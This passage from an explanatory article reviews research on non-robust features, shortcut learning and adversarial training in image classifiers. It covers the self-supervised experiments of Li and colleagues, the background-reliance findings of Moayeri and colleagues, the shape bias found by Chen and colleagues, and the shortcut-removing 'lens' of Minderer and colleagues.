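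Scans from a new hospital would better distinguish these two cases. The researchers acknowledge that all their shifts were artificial and suggest testing on independently collected data. They also used only one architecture and 32-by-32-pixel images. Training on damaged images might have narrowed the gap, but they did not try it.

### Learning without class labels

In self-supervised learning, the training task comes from the images themselves, so nobody has to label them. Li and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, compared ordinary supervised training with three self-supervised methods:

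- **Contrastive learning** makes altered copies of each picture and trains the network to give copies of the same picture similar activations and different pictures different ones.
- **Masked image modelling** hides parts of a picture and trains the network to fill them in.
- **Diffusion** adds noise to a picture and trains the network to remove it.

To measure how much such a network has learned about the classes, researchers freeze it and train a linear classifier on its activations. Li and colleagues argued that a truly useful feature should give good results after each of these kinds of training. In their view, predicting the label in supervised training is not enough, because a network can also learn to classify by a meaningless pattern someone has planted in the images.

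They built a robust and a non-robust training set in the same way as the robustified set and its control, by altering unrelated photographs to match a network's activations. For the non-robust set, they limited the changes to an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For each kind of training, they calculated

relative usefulness = accuracy after training on the altered set / accuracy after training on natural images

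On CIFAR-10, the lowest relative usefulness across the four kinds of training was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the non-robust set. The contrast was greater on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Training on Tiny-ImageNet | Robust set | Non-robust set |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |

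Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", which help with one kind of training and are nearly useless for the others.

The ratios are not corrected for guessing, so a low ratio can still reflect some learning. A contrastive network in the same paper was 78.51% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. If that was the baseline, guessing would give a ratio of 0.13, and the contrastive result for the non-robust set, 0.433, would correspond to an accuracy of about 34%.

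### Is the signal just too faint?

Training without labels may also be a poor way to learn a faint pattern. A network trained to fill in missing patches has to reproduce the visible photograph, and a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 0.5 barely affects how well it does this. Contrastive learning usually trains a network to produce the same activations for cropped and recoloured copies of an image, which somewhat discourages it from using patterns that these changes destroy. In supervised training, by contrast, the perturbation is the only thing in the image that helps to predict the label.

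The final linear classifier makes this problem worse. Li and colleagues trained it on the same altered images as the rest of the network, so it had to predict the label from activations that mostly reflected a photograph unrelated to that label. Its accuracy would probably be low even if the perturbations contained a lot of information about the class. The robust set avoids the problem because its visible content matches its labels.

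An experiment in the paper's appendix partly addresses this objection. Li and colleagues built new non-robust datasets by attacking self-supervised networks, starting from random noise so that no unrelated photograph would interfere with the patterns. The table shows accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, where guessing gives 10%.

| Network that supplied the patterns | Supervised training | Contrastive training | Masked training | Diffusion training |
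|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.71% | 60.02% | 10.09% | 13.66% |
| Masked | 12.02% | 21.65% | 22.19% | 15.47% |
| Diffusion | 14.07% | 14.11% | 18.07% | 31.08% |

A network trained contrastively learned a great deal from the contrastive network's patterns. It still reached 41.80% when the patterns were added to unrelated photographs, so a network trained without labels can pick up a faint signal of the right kind.

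Supervised training did much worse on the same two sets, with 18.71% and 22.18%. The faintness of the patterns cannot easily explain this, because supervised training rewards any pattern that predicts the label. This result is the paper's best evidence that different training tasks lead networks to learn different fragile patterns. The other rows are less clear, because masked and diffusion networks learned little even from their own kind of pattern, and the masked network's patterns helped contrastive training almost as much as they helped masked training.

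### Attacks across training tasks

Another test uses adversarial examples and networks that all learned from natural images. Li and colleagues put a linear classifier on top of supervised, contrastive, masked and diffusion networks, made adversarial examples for each, and tested those examples on the other networks. The examples transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between training tasks, even when the supervised and contrastive networks had the same architecture.

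Attacks on the contrastive loss transfer poorly to classifiers partly because of how they are designed. One such attack lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%, while a direct attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.78%. The contrastive attack lowered accuracy to 59.76% when it left out the random image changes and extra layers used in contrastive training. A simpler attack, which pushes the activations away from those of the original image, lowered it to 33.20%. Li and colleagues therefore accept that the distinction between training tasks is not absolute.

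A feature needs only to correlate with the label to be useful in the 2019 sense, and changing the training task does not change that correlation. Even a complete failure to transfer would therefore not show that non-robust features are useless in that sense. A new training task is also not an out-of-distribution test, because the test images stay the same. Features that people want a network to use could fail to transfer too. For example, a tiny lesion may be decisive for a diagnosis but almost irrelevant to a network that fills in missing parts of a scan.

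Self-supervised networks also learn fragile features. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared seven self-supervised ResNet-50s with a supervised one on ImageNet. The supervised network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to an average of 34.5% across several attacks, a relative drop of 55%. The most robust self-supervised network, MoCoV3, fell from 74.6% to 40.5%, a drop of 46%, while SwAV dropped 57%. The loss function alone doesn't determine robustness, since SimCLR uses the same contrastive loss as MoCoV3 but dropped 53%.

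*Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) points out that Li and colleagues evaluated every network by classification. Çağatan and colleagues found that the advantage of self-supervised networks mostly disappeared on other tasks. All eight networks lost roughly three-quarters or more of their score when they had to outline objects or find people in a picture.

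Robustness does not transfer well between training tasks either. Li and colleagues trained self-supervised networks on CIFAR-10 images that had been robustified using a supervised network. AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 reduced the contrastive network's accuracy to 0.23%. Images that appear to contain only robust features therefore do not make a network robust under every kind of training.

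### Why adversarial training can favour a background

Adversarial training makes networks rely less on fragile patterns, but it can strengthen their reliance on a visible shortcut such as a background. In the linear model of Moayeri and colleagues, using a spurious feature forces an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker to spread the budget. Their theorem also covers features that are only partly correlated. It writes the loss under attack as

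c₂ · σ² + (c₁ · σ + ε · ‖θ‖_q)²

σ² is the average squared error on clean data, ‖θ‖_q is again the dual norm of the weights, and c₁ and c₂ are constants of about 0.80 and 0.36. The best model without an attack puts all its weight on the core features, which determine the answer. When there is an attack, the best model has smaller weights, which slightly increase its error on clean data.

Suppose there is one core feature, with a correct weight of 1, and one spurious feature, which has a correlation of r with the core feature. Once the core weight drops below 1, the predictions become too small. Some weight on the spurious feature can make up part of the difference, but its cost depends on the attacker's norm:

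- **ℓ2 attacks.** A tiny second weight hardly changes the Euclidean length of the weights, so the best model uses the spurious feature whenever r is positive.
- **ℓ1 attacks.** Only the largest weight counts, so spurious weight costs nothing until it is as large as the core weight.
- **ℓ∞ attacks.** Weight costs the same on either feature, but spurious weight recovers only r times as much as core weight, so the best model leaves it at zero.

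The result for ℓ∞ attacks changes if the spurious feature has a larger scale than the core feature. If its values are k times as large, its weight recovers k · r times as much as the core feature's weight, where r is the correlation. The model uses the spurious feature once k · r is greater than 1. With a correlation of 0.8, this happens when the spurious feature has more than 1.25 times the scale of the core feature.

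The theorem assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input. This is roughly true when the spurious feature is an image's background, but not when it is the object's colour.

### Tests with real backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues found a similar difference between norms in image networks. One of their tests used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water. In 95% of the training images, the background matched the bird's type. They froze each network and trained a new final layer on these images. All ten ℓ2 adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy on mismatched backgrounds than standard networks with the same architecture, as did six of the ten ℓ∞ ones. This extra loss generally grew with the perturbation budget used in training.

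They also added noise to the object or its surroundings and compared the losses in accuracy. Adversarial training with ℓ2 attacks made networks less sensitive to the object relative to its surroundings, both on a ten-class task and on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With ℓ∞ attacks, this happened only on the ten-class task. The researchers suggest that backgrounds differ less from class to class when there are 1,000 classes, so a smaller perturbation can make a background match the wrong class. In the linear model, this corresponds to a spurious feature with a smaller scale.

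ℓ∞ adversarial training seemed to make some of the wider networks tested rely less on backgrounds than a standard network does. The theorem can explain why a model might ignore a spurious feature under ℓ∞ attacks, but not why it would rely on that feature less than a model with standard training does.

A possible reason is that the core features were easier to separate. Wang and colleagues found that ℓ∞ perturbations can weaken even a very strong shortcut when core features are easier to separate. They measured separability by the distance between the class means relative to the spread within each class. They saw no consistent improvement of this kind with ℓ2 perturbations.

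The theory simplifies adversarial training by attacking one classifier and training another on the resulting examples. Repeating the attack at every training step gave similar results on artificial two-dimensional data. The experiments left out photographs because it is hard to measure how separable the features of a real image are.

*Corner Cases* (2025) cites work in which a network's reliance on spurious features depended more on its training data than on how researchers trained it.

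### Less texture, more shape

Adversarial training does reduce reliance on another visible shortcut, texture. Chen and colleagues trained AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 against ℓ2 perturbations of size up to 3, then tested them on the cue-conflict images, in which the shape indicates one class and the texture another. On average, 67% of the answers that matched either cue matched the shape, compared with 25% for the standard versions of the networks.

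They also removed one cue at a time from ImageNet photographs that both versions of a network had classified correctly. The table gives the results for ResNet-50.

| Altered images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Cut into squares and shuffled | 58.04% | 34.46% |
| Repainted in a random style | 10.68% | 15.62% |
| Reduced to pure black and white | 16.96% | 53.89% |
| Reduced to silhouettes | 3.95% | 22.30% |

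Shuffling, which destroys the overall shape, hurt the adversarially trained network more than the standard one. The standard network suffered more from the other changes, which remove or replace texture. The other two architectures mostly followed the same pattern, though the adversarially trained GoogLeNet did slightly worse than the standard one on repainted images.

Greater reliance on shape is compatible with greater reliance on backgrounds. The silhouettes have no background, so they show that the network can use shape when nothing else is available. Shape and background are both large patterns, which a small perturbation cannot easily change, while texture often depends on fine detail. Adversarial training favours features that are hard to change in this way, whether or not people want the network to use them.

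Chen and colleagues found that many units in the adversarially trained networks responded to simpler patterns than before, such as colours and textures, rather than becoming shape detectors. They also found that units which detect textures could help the network recognise shapes. The preference for shape must therefore come largely from how the network combines these units.

*Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) notes that lower accuracy on clean images makes such networks less attractive where attacks are unlikely. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.13% to 57.90%.

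### A network that erases shortcuts

Researchers can also use an adversary specifically to remove shortcuts. *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Minderer, Bachem and colleagues, 2020) does this for tasks in which a network learns from unlabelled images. In one task, the network sees a picture turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and has to name the rotation. The designers hoped that this would require the network to recognise the object, but it can read the rotation from a watermark instead. In tasks that compare patches of a picture, a network can use the faint colour fringes that camera lenses produce.

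Minderer and colleagues placed a small second network, which they called a lens, in front of the main one. The lens changes each image to make the task harder, and a penalty keeps the changes small:

lens loss = −(task loss on the changed image) + λ · ‖x − lens(x)‖²

In most tasks, the main network trains on both the changed and the original images. The method assumes that the features easiest for a network to use are also the easiest for an adversary to remove.

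To test this, they added a small arrow to CIFAR-10 images that showed which way was up. After training on the rotation task, a linear classifier on the network's activations named the object correctly in only 17.8% of ordinary images. With the lens, it was right 76.8% of the time, close to the 81.8% reached without the arrow. For artificial colour fringes, the lens raised accuracy from 19.3% to 73.5%.

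The gains were smaller on ImageNet, which had no artificially added shortcut. Besides rotation, the tasks were matching altered copies of the same picture, locating one patch relative to another, and putting nine shuffled patches in order. The table compares the lens with one-step adversarial training.

| Training task | No adversary | One-step attack | Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 46.6% | 48.1% | 48.6% |
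| Matching copies | 43.7% | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| Relative position | 40.2% | 41.9% | 42.1% |
| Shuffled patches | 37.2% | 39.3% | 40.9% |

The lens also improved accuracy on Places205, a dataset of scenes such as airfields and kitchens, for networks trained on any of the four tasks. One-step adversarial training slightly reduced accuracy on this dataset for two of the tasks. On the images with conflicting shape and texture, networks trained with the lens chose the shape more often.

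Training on frames from YouTube videos instead of ImageNet lowered accuracy on ImageNet, and the lens recovered about half of the drop. Video frames often contain captions and logos, which make the rotation task easy. The lens trained on these frames altered overlaid text more strongly than the one trained on ImageNet.

### What an adversary can afford to erase

The lens removes watermarks, while adversarial training often strengthens reliance on backgrounds. A likely reason is that the lens's penalty adds up the squared changes to all the pixel values, so it allows large changes to a small area. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing one pixel from black to white adds 3 to the sum, one for each colour channel, while shifting every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.05 adds 7.7. A lens should therefore be able to erase the one-pixel shortcut of Wu and colleagues with only a small penalty, although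 adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 could not remove it. The penalty for replacing a whole background would be very large.

One experiment by Minderer and colleagues supports this explanation. Researchers normally prepare images for the relative-position task by hand to hide known shortcuts. The lens could replace the step that randomly removes colour, but not the one that standardises the colours of each patch. Minderer and colleagues think this is because shifting the colour of a whole patch incurs too large a penalty.

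The lens also changes features that people might want a network to use. On the rotation task, it altered the eyes and noses of dogs, because these show which way up a picture is. The researchers therefore defined a shortcut only by how easily it solves the training task, not by whether it is undesirable. To avoid losing useful information, they fed activations from both the original and the changed images to the final classifier. Using the changed images alone still gave better results than training without the lens.

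With SimCLR, the lens mainly blurred fine detail and weakened colours. It raised the share of shape-based decisions from 28.86% to over 40%, but accuracy on ImageNet never exceeded the 68.90% reached without the lens. SimCLR already blurs and recolours its training images, which may leave few harmful shortcuts for the lens to remove.

On 19 other tasks, the lens raised SimCLR's average score from 48.79 to 51.51. Nearly all of the gain came from specialised images and from tasks about the structure of a scene, where the score rose from 33.82 to 40.17. On natural photographs, the score fell slightly, from 51.08 to 49.96. Colour and fine detail therefore seem to have helped more with images like those in ImageNet than with others.

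Minderer and colleagues left supervised training to later work. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) applies a related method to it, training the classifier on adversarial images generated by a second network. The compromise of keeping both versions of each feature is less suitable for supervised training, because a classifier that still has access to the shortcut can keep using it.
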